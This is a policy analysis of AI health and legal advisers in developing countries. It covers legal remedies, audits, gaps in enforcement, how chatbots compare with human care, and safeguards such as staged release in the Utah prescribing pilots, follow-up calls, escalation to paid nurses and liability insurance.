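### What a user in Kenya, India or Nigeria could do

No court or regulator in Kenya, India or Nigeria appears to have decided a case about harmful advice from a general-purpose chatbot. All three countries have consumer laws that might apply, and cases on other subjects give some idea of how successful a user's claim could be.

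In Kenya, a user could sue, or complain to the Competition Authority, which enforces consumer protection rules. The medical council can discipline doctors but not chatbots. The country's data protection commissioner could help if a provider leaked a medical conversation, but is less suited to a complaint that the advice was wrong.

A foreign provider couldn't assume that Kenyan courts would refuse to hear a case against it. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear a claim that Meta's algorithms had promoted posts that fuelled violence in Ethiopia. The ruling settled only where the claimants could sue. It came more than two years after they filed, which would be a long wait for a family with medical bills from harmful advice.

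India has the most accessible system on paper. Under its Consumer Protection Act of 2019, people can complain to a consumer commission where they live, and the Supreme Court has held that an arbitration clause doesn't prevent this. A separate regulator, the Central Consumer Protection Authority, can act against misleading advertisements and practices that affect many people.

But the Act excludes services provided free of charge. In *Indian Medical Association v. V.P. Shantha* (1995), the Supreme Court held that an earlier version of the law covered paid medical care but not hospitals that treated everyone for free. A provider could therefore argue that someone using a free chatbot isn't a consumer. The user might reply that their data counts as payment, or that subscribers pay for the service as a whole. The court accepted an argument similar to the second for hospitals where paying patients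 supported those treated for free. Until a court decides the question for chatbots, people who rely on free ones because they can't afford paid advice may have the weakest claims when that advice harms them.

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission has shown that it can punish a foreign technology company. It fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over how WhatsApp handled Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The case concerned a policy that applied to every user, which is easier to prove than a bad answer that an AI gave to one person. In a related dispute with Nigeria's data protection regulator, Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country.

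Smaller or poorer countries may find such warnings harder to ignore. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy paper for the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, notes that the EU's AI rules provoked threats of tariffs. Dias expects that developing countries that passed similar rules would face the same pressure and be less able to resist it, especially if they depend on foreign aid.

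Evidence held abroad is also hard to get. Dias explains that a US privacy law stops American companies from giving personal communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless the two countries have a suitable agreement. The law was written for services such as messaging and cloud storage, but it probably covers many chatbot conversations too. Users can hand over their own copies, but these wouldn't show which instructions the provider had given the model or whether other people had received the same wrong answer.

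A person's options after harmful advice may depend more on which organisation runs the adviser than on the country's laws. A Kenyan mother who gets bad advice from the PROMPTS text service can complain to Jacaranda Health, the Kenyan organisation that runs it. If she gets the same advice from a general chatbot, she may have to pursue a company in San Francisco. Responsibility can also be unclear in public services. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an AI platform for farmers in Kenya and India that combined data, models and services from several organisations. Its developers had tested the answers carefully but had no procedure for AI-related incidents, and it was unclear who would be responsible once the advice reached a farmer.

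### Checking systems before anyone complains

If few harmed people can get a remedy, it makes sense to look for errors without waiting for complaints. But it is hard to find anyone with both the duty and the money to do this. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that checking lags behind deployment in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia because nobody requires or pays for it.

They support this with their own experience at Eticas, an organisation that audits AI. No law required the audits and assessments they carried out in these regions. Each happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN body chose to pay for it. They describe the work as small and inexpensive, and it found problems in every system. Eticas benefits if funders demand more audits, but its examples do support the case.

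A Latin American government used a model to identify children at risk. The model's developers reported a score of 0.94 for how well it ranked children by risk, where 1 is perfect. At the cut-off that triggered an alert, it caught only 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families, although the score could be misread as meaning that the model was right 94% of the time.

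Such separations affected about three children in 1,000. At that rate, there would be about 11,700 cases among the 3.9 million children in the data, and the model would miss nearly 3,200 of them. A social worker who trusted the 0.94 score might have ignored a child because the model hadn't raised an alert. A health chatbot's overall accuracy could likewise hide a poor record on rare emergencies.

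Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone acted on its recommendations. A private audit can still help if the operator fixes the faults it finds, but users, journalists and other governments can't check whether that happened, and developers of similar systems can't learn from the mistakes.

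Funders could require independent evaluations without waiting for new laws. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year dedicated to AI in international development, and they know of none that makes an independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. Such a condition could cover a ministry's farming chatbot, but not a general chatbot that a farmer downloads, because that doesn't need a development grant.

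#### Policies without staff

New AI rules won't help much if no one can enforce them. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, draw on their experience as civil servants in Bangladesh. The country's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, but Chowdhury and Das expect one of them, the data authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan, most with no background in machine learning.

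They found similar gaps elsewhere as of April 2026:

- Ghana launched its AI strategy in October 2023, but the Responsible AI Office it promised still didn't exist.
- Rwanda needed an estimated $76.5 million over five years for its AI policy, and had raised $1.2 million by 2023.
- Indonesia had yet to create the AI Ethics Council that its 2020 strategy called for.

These examples are weaker than the article's title suggests, because most are strategies or policies rather than laws. Rwanda approved its policy only in April 2023, so a figure from that year is weak evidence of what it raised later. The evidence does show that a government can announce an oversight body years before anyone works there. A citizen who reads about the policy may wrongly believe that someone is checking.

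Budgets also differ widely. Dias puts India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety at roughly $2 million and Brazil's at $7 million, against $65 million for the UK's AI safety institute in 2025. Even a large institute might not help much with everyday advice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that these institutes mainly examine advanced models for dangers such as biological and cyber attacks, and that their mandates don't include monitoring how systems affect the public once they are in use.

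The EU is also behind, despite having far more money and experience. Only eight of its 27 member states had formally named their AI Act enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline, according to Chowdhury and Das. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients and some AI in medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

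The delay could be sensible if it gives regulators time to recruit staff and finish the technical standards, which were also late. The delay may also matter outside Europe. One specialist told Dias that the companies checking their AI in developing countries were mainly those with international clients, and that they did so because of rules such as the EU's. But even the full Act might not treat a general chatbot as high-risk if its provider says it isn't intended for medical use.

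### Patients of human doctors rarely get compensation either

Comparing AI with doctors can make AI look worse than it deserves, because courts and licensing boards fail many patients too. The best-known evidence is *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991), which matched the records of more than 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims and estimated that only 1.5% of negligent injuries led to a claim.

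People who do make a valid claim often win, but it takes years. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims in the United States. Patients received money in 73% of the claims that involved an injury caused by an error. Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and lawyers, courts and other administration cost 54 cents for every dollar paid to patients.

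Multiplying 1.5% by 73% suggests that about 11 in 1,000 negligently injured patients received compensation, though this is a rough estimate because the two studies covered different periods and patients. That is still very low for a rich country with licensed doctors, detailed medical records and plenty of lawyers. The figure of three in 1,000 in the chatbot example is invented, so nobody can say whether AI users do worse.

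It is also unclear whether the threat of being sued makes doctors safer. Mansi and colleagues cite research that found mixed effects on the quality of care, and other work suggesting that doctors' fear of lawsuits often raises costs for patients. Licensing also has gaps. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016), Studdert, Bismark and colleagues found that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid claims over a decade. Some worked in specialties where lawsuits are common, but the figure suggests that licensing boards let some doctors with poor records keep practising.

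These failures weaken the argument that an AI adviser is unsafe mainly because its users can't sue, but someone still needs to collect evidence of harm. Researchers could identify that 1% because US law requires insurers and others to report malpractice payments to a national database under the doctor's name. Other researchers used hospital records to find negligent injuries even when patients never complained. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice at home may leave no record outside the conversation, in which case neither method would find the injury.

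## When imperfect advice is better than none

Human professionals also make mistakes that nobody fixes, so whether an AI adviser does more good than harm depends on what it replaces. For the parent with the feverish child, the alternative could be a good doctor, an overworked clinic, an untrained drug seller, a web search or no help at all. A chatbot that is much worse than the doctor could still be much better than the drug seller.

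### How good the alternatives are

Researchers measure ordinary care by training local people to act as patients and sending them to clinics with memorised symptoms. The staff can't tell which patients are actors, and the researchers can compare the care given with the care those symptoms call for. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,861 such visits in four countries. The actors complained of a cough that had lasted two or three weeks, and mentioned fever and night sweats if asked. A clinician who hears this should order a test for tuberculosis, such as a chest X-ray or a laboratory test of what the patient coughs up.

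| Where the actors went | Visits | Provider ordered a tuberculosis test | Provider gave no antibiotic, steroid or unidentifiable medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| County hospitals, China | 21 | 90% | 71% |
| Public clinics, South Africa | 143 | At least 84% | 92% |
| Public and private clinics, Nairobi | 42 | At least 50% | 0% |
| Informal clinics, Patna, India | 184 | 4% | 5% |

Informal providers, who have no standard medical degree, make up 42% of all providers in Patna. A chatbot that told someone with this cough to get a tuberculosis test would give better advice than patients got in about 96% of those visits, provided the person could find somewhere to be tested. It also couldn't sell them steroids, which can hide symptoms and delay diagnosis. Some providers might have ordered a test if the patient had come back, and the samples don't represent whole countries, but the difference between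 Patna's informal clinics and China's county hospitals is very large.

The quality of informal care also varies within India. *Informal Providers*, a review of primary care in South Asia, reports that informal providers' accuracy in diagnosing tuberculosis ranged from 5% in the worst-performing states to 93% in the best. It also cites a study of rural Madhya Pradesh in which 67% of health care providers had no medical qualification. Even at public facilities there, untrained staff provided 63% of the care, so a patient who reaches one may still not see a doctor.

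Trained doctors often make mistakes too. In *The impact of provider-patient communication skills on primary healthcare quality*, actors visited primary care doctors in rural China, posing as patients with one of three illnesses. The doctors gave an entirely wrong diagnosis in 57.5% of visits and the correct treatment in 39.7%. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, actors presented symptoms of diabetes. About 80% of the diagnoses were correct, but only 34% of the treatment plans were.

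Comparing these results with a chatbot's score on written cases would be misleading, because clinicians also do much better on written cases than in person. When researchers gave clinicians the tuberculosis case as a written exercise, the share who chose an X-ray or laboratory test was 47 percentage points higher in China, and 62 points higher in Delhi, than when an actor had visited the same clinicians. There is a similar gap for chatbots. In the Oxford-led trial, the models did far better on the full written cases than the people using them did. A fair test would compare what two patients with the same symptoms did after one saw a clinician and the other used a chatbot.

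Many clinicians apparently know what to do and don't do it, so giving them more knowledge may not help much. But Daniels and colleagues found that Indian providers responded strongly to information a patient brought, such as an abnormal X-ray or a positive laboratory result. A chatbot that helped a patient explain how long a cough had lasted and ask for a test might therefore improve a visit to a mediocre clinic. This is only a plausible guess, because none of the actors who posed as patients in the study brought advice from an AI.

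Outside medicine, AI has beaten a realistic alternative in at least one narrow task. The World Bank reports that Nuru, a phone app for farmers, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural extension officers did. Broader advice can be harder to use. An AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners in Kenya on stock, answering customers and marketing, but it helped only businesses that were already doing well, whose owners were better at choosing and applying the advice. This weakens the case that any advice is better than none, because the people with the least help elsewhere may also be the least able to pick out the good suggestions.

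### A worked example of displacement

Suppose 1,000 people have the same symptom and 50 of them are seriously ill. Without AI, 20 of the 50 would travel to a clinic and 30 would stay at home. A chatbot can persuade some of the 30 to go, but it can also wrongly reassure some of the 20 into staying at home, an effect called displacement.

| Seriously ill people | No AI | Better AI | Worse AI |
|---|---|---|---|
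| Would have gone anyway, and still go | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Go because the AI persuaded them | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Total who reach the clinic | 20 | 31 | 16 |

The better AI persuades 15 people to go to the clinic and wrongly reassures four, a net gain of 11. The worse AI persuades eight and wrongly reassures 12, a net loss of four. Even the better AI harms four people who would have been all right without it, and they may be harder to notice than the 15 who turn up at the clinic.

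The same AI can help in one place and harm in another. The better AI persuades half of those who would have stayed at home to go, and puts off a fifth of those who would have gone. In a city where 45 of the 50 would have gone anyway, it would persuade 2.5 people on average and put off nine. The worse AI persuades about 27% and puts off 60%. In a village where only five of the 50 would have gone, it would still persuade 12 and put off three.

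Let *g* be the share of seriously ill people who would seek care without the AI, *p* the share of the others whom it persuades to seek care, and *r* the share of those already planning to seek care whom it wrongly reassures. The AI increases the number who seek care if (1 − *g*) × *p* > *g* × *r*, or equivalently if *g* < *p* ÷ (*p* + *r*). The better AI therefore helps wherever fewer than 71% would have sought care anyway, and the worse one wherever fewer than 31% would. In practice, *p* would probably be lower in a remote village, because a long journey makes people harder to persuade.

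#### Adding false alarms and a clinic short of supplies

The other 950 people aren't seriously ill. Suppose 80 of them would visit the clinic without AI, and the better AI sends another 100. The clinic can treat only half of those who arrive, and it doesn't sort them by urgency.

Without AI, 100 people arrive and the clinic treats 50, including 10 of the 20 who are seriously ill. With the better AI, 211 people arrive. If the clinic could still treat half of them, it would treat 15.5 seriously ill people on average, so the gain would fall from 11 to 5.5.

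But if 211 people turn up at a clinic with enough medicine for 50, it can treat fewer than a quarter of them. Despite the better advice, the clinic would treat about seven of the seriously ill, compared with ten if nobody had used the AI. A nurse at the door could prevent this by picking out the sickest people, since there is enough medicine for all 31 of the seriously ill.

False alarms on this scale are quite possible. ChatGPT Health, for example, usually overstated the urgency of minor illnesses when it had no test results. An AI that was better at telling people when they could safely stay at home would help the clinic and save families the journey.

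#### What is known about these rates

Surveys and trials give only a rough idea of the real numbers. Gallup's US survey found that some people skipped visits because of AI advice, but it did not measure how many of them needed one. In Rwanda, the share of patients who followed a referral rose by 30.1% when AI immediately graded photographs of their eyes for damage from diabetes, compared with when people graded them later. Quick results evidently help, though these patients had already reached a clinic with a camera.

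The World Bank also says that Kenyan mothers with access to the PROMPTS text service sought care more often. That may be true of routine care, but the trial found no clear effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, the behaviour that matters in the example.

### The case for moving quickly

Supporters of rapid adoption argue that people who need help now can't wait for enough doctors to qualify. The World Bank points out that building expertise through education and training can take generations, and argues that where skilled staff are critically scarce, AI "may be the only realistic strategy" for providing some services at scale. In the press release for the bank's 2026 *World Development Report*, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that AI "has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it", and that they "must hurry".

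Lower-income countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones, electricity 40 years after, and computers and the internet 20 years after. By contrast, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The bank thinks countries that fail to build on this early start could fall further behind.

Neil Pakenham-Walsh, an advocate of free access to health information, coordinates Healthcare Information For All, a network with 20,000 members in 180 countries. In *Dr Bot* (2025), a forum post about Charlotte Blease's book of the same name, he responds to her question about what use an accurate AI is to patients without electricity or medicine. He replies that families with few resources still have to decide what to do, and that an AI, unlike a printed manual, can adapt its advice to what they have.

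Pakenham-Walsh asked ChatGPT what to do for a one-year-old in rural Uganda who had had diarrhoea for three days and could no longer sit up. The traditional healer was a minute away and the clinic was an hour's walk away. ChatGPT identified an emergency and recommended going to the clinic. It also advised against giving leftover medicines or Coca-Cola, and explained how to continue breastfeeding and mix a solution of sugar, salt and clean water for the journey.

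This advice remains useful when the doctor is far away. But Pakenham-Walsh knew which details to include, and real users often leave out important facts. He also notes that he hadn't tried asking the question in Luganda or Swahili.

About five million children under five die each year, and Pakenham-Walsh considers poor or delayed decisions a major cause. If AI advice could prevent even 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 50,000 preventable deaths. But 50,000 more children would die each year if the advice raised the number of deaths by 1%. The preventable deaths are therefore a strong argument against delay only if there is good reason to think the advice helps overall.

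In a report on AI in poorer countries for the funder Coefficient Giving, the research organisation Rethink Priorities argues that existing software is often good enough to improve on having no doctor or expert available. It uses this judgement to support subsidising local servers that could run AI tools. The judgement compares software only with having no expert, so a funder can't infer from it what would happen in a district with a mediocre clinic.

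### The case for caution

Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, is hopeful about AI but worries about how people announce its results. *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026) argues that the greatest danger in a revolution is "a premature celebration". His example is AI Consult, the tool used at Penda Health's clinics. The first study of it attracted international attention, but the later randomised trial didn't establish that the tool reduced treatment failures.

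Okumu, who works on AI health projects, thinks AI could help close the gap between what patients need and what they get. Other researchers in Kenya have raised more specific concerns, including that tests of AI neglect tropical diseases and that clinicians may lose their skills.

Results from elsewhere in Africa also support caution. In a Nigerian study described by the World Bank, a language model reviewed health workers' decisions but didn't reliably identify missed diagnoses. The health workers found its feedback helpful but were poor at telling good advice from bad. In Rwanda, researchers wanted a model to make referral decisions from recordings of consultations, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

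There are also few rigorous studies of any kind. A review for the World Bank began with 9,762 studies of AI in digital health. Only 57 tested AI in frontline care with real patients and health workers in places with few resources, and only 17 offered causal evidence about health, quality of care or efficiency.

### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Despite its call to hurry, the World Bank labels large language models in frontline health care "Not yet a priority". It is more enthusiastic about narrower tools, such as software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, but even their value depends on what would be used otherwise. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, such software was cheaper and more accurate than having radiologists read the images. At mobile health camps in Nigeria, adding the software to questions about symptoms found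 only eight more cases and made screening much more expensive.

The remaining disagreement comes partly from picturing different patients. Pakenham-Walsh describes a family deciding alone at home, while Okumu writes about clinics that already have clinicians. Both could be right, since an AI that improves on a frightened parent's guess may add little to a trained clinician's judgement. A survey of what people in a district currently do when they fall ill would help show which description fits that district.

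They also need to know whether people act on the advice, and whether the clinic can treat those who come. If a government knew how many seriously ill people a chatbot persuaded to go to the clinic and how many it wrongly reassured, it could replace the example's invented numbers with real ones. Without those numbers, a count of satisfied users is almost no help, because people who were wrongly reassured may be satisfied too.

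Another disagreement is over how quickly anyone would correct a mistake. Rapid adoption is less risky if someone notices bad advice within weeks and can make the provider fix it. The World Bank recommends starting with voluntary industry standards and existing laws, but acknowledges that many developing countries lack the resources to enforce their consumer protection and privacy laws. Kenya's slow regulation of digital lenders is a reason to be less optimistic about fixing problems after adoption.

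Delaying an AI adviser produces better evidence only if someone collects it in the meantime. Settling whether a tool like AI Consult prevents treatment failures would take a trial many times larger than Penda's. If nobody pays for such a trial, people without doctors go without advice for longer, and governments still don't know whether the tool works. Many people already have general chatbots on their phones, so a ministry that postpones its own service may also leave them with one that nobody has adapted to local conditions.

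### Whether AI weakens institutions or helps them grow

An AI that helps people today could still leave them worse off in 20 years if governments stop training the professionals it stands in for. People who can get an answer from a phone may complain less about a closed clinic, and a finance ministry may treat the chatbot as a reason not to reopen it. AI could also lead governments to hire more staff. In the worked example, the better AI brings another 11 seriously ill people to the clinic, and the longer queue is a reason to hire another nurse. All this is conjecture, and most of the relevant evidence comes from other services and other kinds of work.

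Mobile money is an encouraging precedent, because its payment records seem to have helped people get formal loans. If an AI provider shared records of users' questions and protected their privacy, a health ministry could similarly see where people can't find care. But banks expected to profit from their new customers, while a clinic that treats poor patients for free needs more public money for each additional patient.

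Canada's tax agency is a less encouraging example. It cut its call staff while diverting more callers to recorded messages, though the diversion may not have caused the cuts.

AI may also give professionals fewer chances to learn on the job. The World Bank reports that generative AI reduced job advertisements in China and India, with entry-level workers among the hardest hit. It warns that fewer entry-level jobs mean fewer chances to learn at work. If law firms used AI for the work they now give to new graduates, they could have fewer experienced lawyers a decade later. The Indian figures cover the white-collar jobs most exposed to AI, so we can only guess whether they apply to doctors or legal-aid lawyers.

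Very poor countries often have hardly any specialists to displace. Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in high-income countries. Software that reads X-rays could let less specialised staff screen patients, and the cases it found might strengthen the argument for training more specialists, but a ministry could also decide that it no longer needed them. Technology can support health workers in some settings. In Mali, improving the reliability of a phone app for community health workers more than doubled their chances of completing the minimum number of home visits.

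Whether AI supplements or replaces human services may depend more on funding than on anyone's intentions. Rethink Priorities roughly estimates that donors have committed $302 million to beneficial uses of AI in low- and middle-income countries since 2017. It expects official aid to shrink over the next five years, while technology companies' commitments could far exceed the loss. If companies pay for software and nobody replaces the aid that pays for nurses, services could shift towards AI without any government choosing that. Companies could make this less likely by also paying for the nurses behind a service like PROMPTS.

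Taxes can also encourage employers to automate instead of hiring. The World Bank says American businesses pay less than 5% tax on automation equipment and software, compared with an average of 25% on the cost of hiring people for the same tasks. It advises developing countries not to copy this. The advice concerns businesses in general, but a private clinic choosing between another clinical officer and an AI subscription would face the same incentive.

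A mistaken cut in training would take a long time to reverse. Suppose a country trains 200 clinical officers a year and, relying on AI, reduces the number to 180. After ten years it has 200 fewer officers than it would have had. If the AI then works less well than hoped, or its provider leaves the country, training 220 a year would take another ten years to make up the shortfall. The first extra students would need three years to qualify.

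## Safeguards that can be built where institutions are missing

Training more clinical officers or lawyers takes years, but a country could more quickly build some of the protections that normally surround their advice. For an AI adviser, these could include testing in local languages and conditions, staged release, follow-up calls to users, a local complaints office, liability insurance, and paid staff who take over hard cases.

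### Paid staff who take over hard cases

Escalation works only if the person who receives a case has time to deal with it. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight AI projects in education, health, farming and law across seven countries, including India, Kenya and Colombia. In June and July 2025 they interviewed 17 developers and subject experts who worked on the projects. Two Indian health projects relied on human experts, with very different results.

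ASHABot answers questions from about 5,000 community health workers over WhatsApp, using a library of verified information. When the library had no answer, the system turned to people:

1. The software forwarded the question to several local experts on WhatsApp.
2. The experts replied when they could. They weren't doctors and might have gaps in their knowledge, so the software collected several replies.
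3. A language model combined the replies into one answer for the health worker.

The health worker usually needed the answer while the patient was there. The experts had their own jobs and often replied too late, after the health worker had looked elsewhere or left the patient without guidance. Asking several experts was a sensible protection against one person's mistake, but waiting for them probably lengthened the delay.

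CataractBot answers questions from eye surgery patients, and doctors check its messages. It worked better because the doctors were already answering patients in WhatsApp groups, and the software made that task easier. Patients also expected their doctors to be busy and could wait for a reply. Dennison and colleagues conclude that AI can strengthen an institution that already has staff and working routines, but "cannot substitute for missing foundations".

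Nobody measured how late the replies were, and this evidence comes from the people who ran the projects. Two of the four researchers had helped develop both systems, though they took no part in the interviews. If anything, their role in development makes the frank account of ASHABot's problems more believable.

PROMPTS, the Kenyan text service for pregnant women, avoids ASHABot's problem by paying nurses to answer urgent messages. It also had to build software to recognise those messages, because standard tools failed on texts that mixed English with local languages. Dennison and colleagues report that this took roughly 100,000 past messages labelled by hand.

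To illustrate the cost with invented figures, suppose a service receives 10,000 questions a day and passes 5% of them to nurses, who spend six minutes on each. That is 50 hours of work, or just over six eight-hour shifts. At $40 a shift, the nurses cost $250 a day, or 2.5 cents per question received. A provider could save the $250 by forwarding the questions to nurses at public clinics, but those nurses would have less time for patients at the clinic.

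### Releasing an AI in stages

Staged release means letting an AI act with less supervision only after it has performed well under closer supervision. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments. The one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from an approved list of skin treatments. It must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant, has severe acne or falls outside the pilot's other limits.

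Supervision loosens in three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

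*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the last, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* indicates two physicians and monthly samples.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to checking every prescription.

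In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 checked prescriptions. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of common blood pressure pills could have allowed the AI to renew a riskier drug without real-time review, even if physicians had checked few of its renewals for that drug.

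About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Practitioners were still authorising every renewal, and the state had no robust evidence of benefit.

### What 100 patients can reveal

A hundred patients are too few to reveal a rare harm. If none of them comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same 3 ÷ *n* rule of thumb used to estimate what the Penda trial could rule out. The rule works because the chance of seeing no harm among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true rate, and this falls to about 5% when *p* is 3 ÷ *n*.

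| Patients treated without serious harm | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

The first 100 patients can still expose common faults. If the AI made a mistake with one patient in 20, the chance of it never appearing among those 100 would be under 1%. Physicians would also stop many mistakes before they reached patients, so a first stage without serious harm would reflect the AI and two physicians working together and provide little evidence of what the AI would do alone.

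The physicians' disagreements are more informative, though 100 patients also give only a rough estimate of how often they occur. If the physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Under the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 patients without a serious harm would be reassuring only if someone checked what happened to each patient after treatment. A doctor who agrees with a recommendation on paper can't see a later allergic reaction.

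Utah's numbers are easier to defend for acne creams than they would be for feverish children. If one feverish child in 100 has a dangerous infection, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 include no such case. An AI would have to recognise 100 dangerous infections in a row to show with reasonable confidence that it misses fewer than 3% of them, and finding that many would take about 10,000 feverish children. A health ministry could therefore define each stage by the number of dangerous cases instead of the number of patients.

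Reviewing prescriptions also takes doctors' time, which is scarce in poor countries. If two physicians each reviewed the first 100 patients' prescriptions, at five minutes per review, they would need about 17 hours between them. If the service grew to 100,000 prescriptions a month, reviewing a 10% sample would take more than 830 hours a month, or about five full-time doctors. A ministry could instead fix the sample at 1,000 a month, because the precision of an estimated error rate depends mostly on how many cases doctors review, not on the percentage.

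### Phoning users to find out what happened

Follow-up calls can find harm that users never report. A caller asks a sample of users whether they recovered, sought care or met a deadline, and a clinician or lawyer then reads the conversations that preceded bad outcomes. Nolla does a version of this through weekly check-ins in its app, and moves patients who aren't improving to a clinician. However, people who stop using the app may also stop answering its questions.

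Suppose an adviser has 100,000 users and seriously harms 100 of them. Follow-up callers would need to interview about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of finding at least one who was harmed. If only 40% of users answer, as happened in the first Penda study in Kenya, they would have to call 7,500 people. At an assumed $1 per call, that would cost $7,500, or 7.5 cents per user.

Users who come to serious harm may be harder to reach because they are in hospital or have died. If they answered half as often as other users, the chance of finding none of them would rise from 5% to about 22%. Callers could reduce this problem by asking users in advance for a relative's number.

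Callers could also start with users whose conversations mention danger signs. If there were 5,000 such users and they included half of the 100 harmed people, 300 completed interviews with that group would give a 95% chance of finding at least one harmed person. Callers would still need to contact some other users at random, because the software may have failed to recognise the most dangerous messages.

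The Kenyan trials show that researchers can, with effort, reach most users of a health service by phone, but the trials didn't test whether follow-up makes a service safer. Follow-up can make a service safer only if someone changes the AI in response to what the callers learn. A service that works by text message already has users' phone numbers, while the provider of a general chatbot would need users' permission to contact them about a medical conversation.

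### Insurance against wrong advice

Insurance could compensate a harmed user without a lawsuit. Amir and colleagues propose it for AI legal services, as an alternative to having a lawyer supervise every answer. If a court dismissed a user's $5,000 small claim because of an AI's mistake, the user would apply directly to the provider's insurer, which might pay the full $5,000 and collect a $1,000 deductible from the provider. The user wouldn't have to prove in court how the software went wrong, and would get the money even if the provider were a start-up with few assets.

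Insurers usually base premiums on past claims, and new AI services have few or none. Amir and colleagues suggest starting with errors that are easy to identify and price, such as a missed filing deadline or a claim in the wrong court. Insurers would base the first premiums on tests of the AI's accuracy, then adjust them using automated audits, random checks and complaints. Cover for advice on harder questions, such as whether to settle, could come later.

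Insurance against hacking provides a precedent. Some insurers scan their customers' computer systems for weaknesses, and one threatens to double the premium if a customer insists on using risky software.

Suppose tests find that an AI gives the wrong deadline to one user in 500, and an insurer guesses that a quarter of those users will lose a $5,000 claim as a result. The expected loss is 0.002 × 0.25 × $5,000 = $2.50 per user. The provider's deductible covers 50 cents of this, so the insurer expects to pay $2. It might charge a premium of $4 per user to cover its costs and the risk that its guess is wrong.

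With 100,000 users, the provider would pay $400,000 in premiums. If it halved its error rate and the insurer halved the premium, the provider would save $200,000, which could pay for a lot of testing. The premium would therefore give the provider a reason to prevent mistakes before anyone complained.

The least certain assumption is that a quarter of misinformed users lose their claims, because tests can measure how often an AI is wrong but not how often people act on its mistakes. If three-quarters of those users lost their claims, the insurer would pay out $6 for every $4 it collected. Follow-up calls to users could improve the guess before the insurer had received many claims.

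Claims may also arrive all at once. The insurer in the example expects 50 a year, but an update that gave every user the wrong deadline could cause thousands. An insurer would probably cap its total payments, which could leave users without full compensation when the damage was greatest. But if most users never realised that the AI had caused their loss, there would be so few claims that premiums would be too low to give the provider much incentive to improve.

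Amir and colleagues don't estimate real premiums or report a trial of the scheme. Utah is trying a simpler version. Companies in its medical pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own funds, and they can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Doctronic says its AI malpractice policy is the first of its kind, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts hadn't yet decided whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is.

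Letting companies insure themselves is a weak point because a company's own funds protect patients only if the money is still there when they file a claim. Outside insurance should solve this problem.

### A complaints office with access to records

A local complaints office would give a harmed user one place to go. To be useful, it would need someone who understands the subject and the power to obtain records and order corrections. The records would include the conversation, the model version and the provider's instructions to the model. An investigator who confirmed a wrong answer could then make the provider search for other users who had received it.

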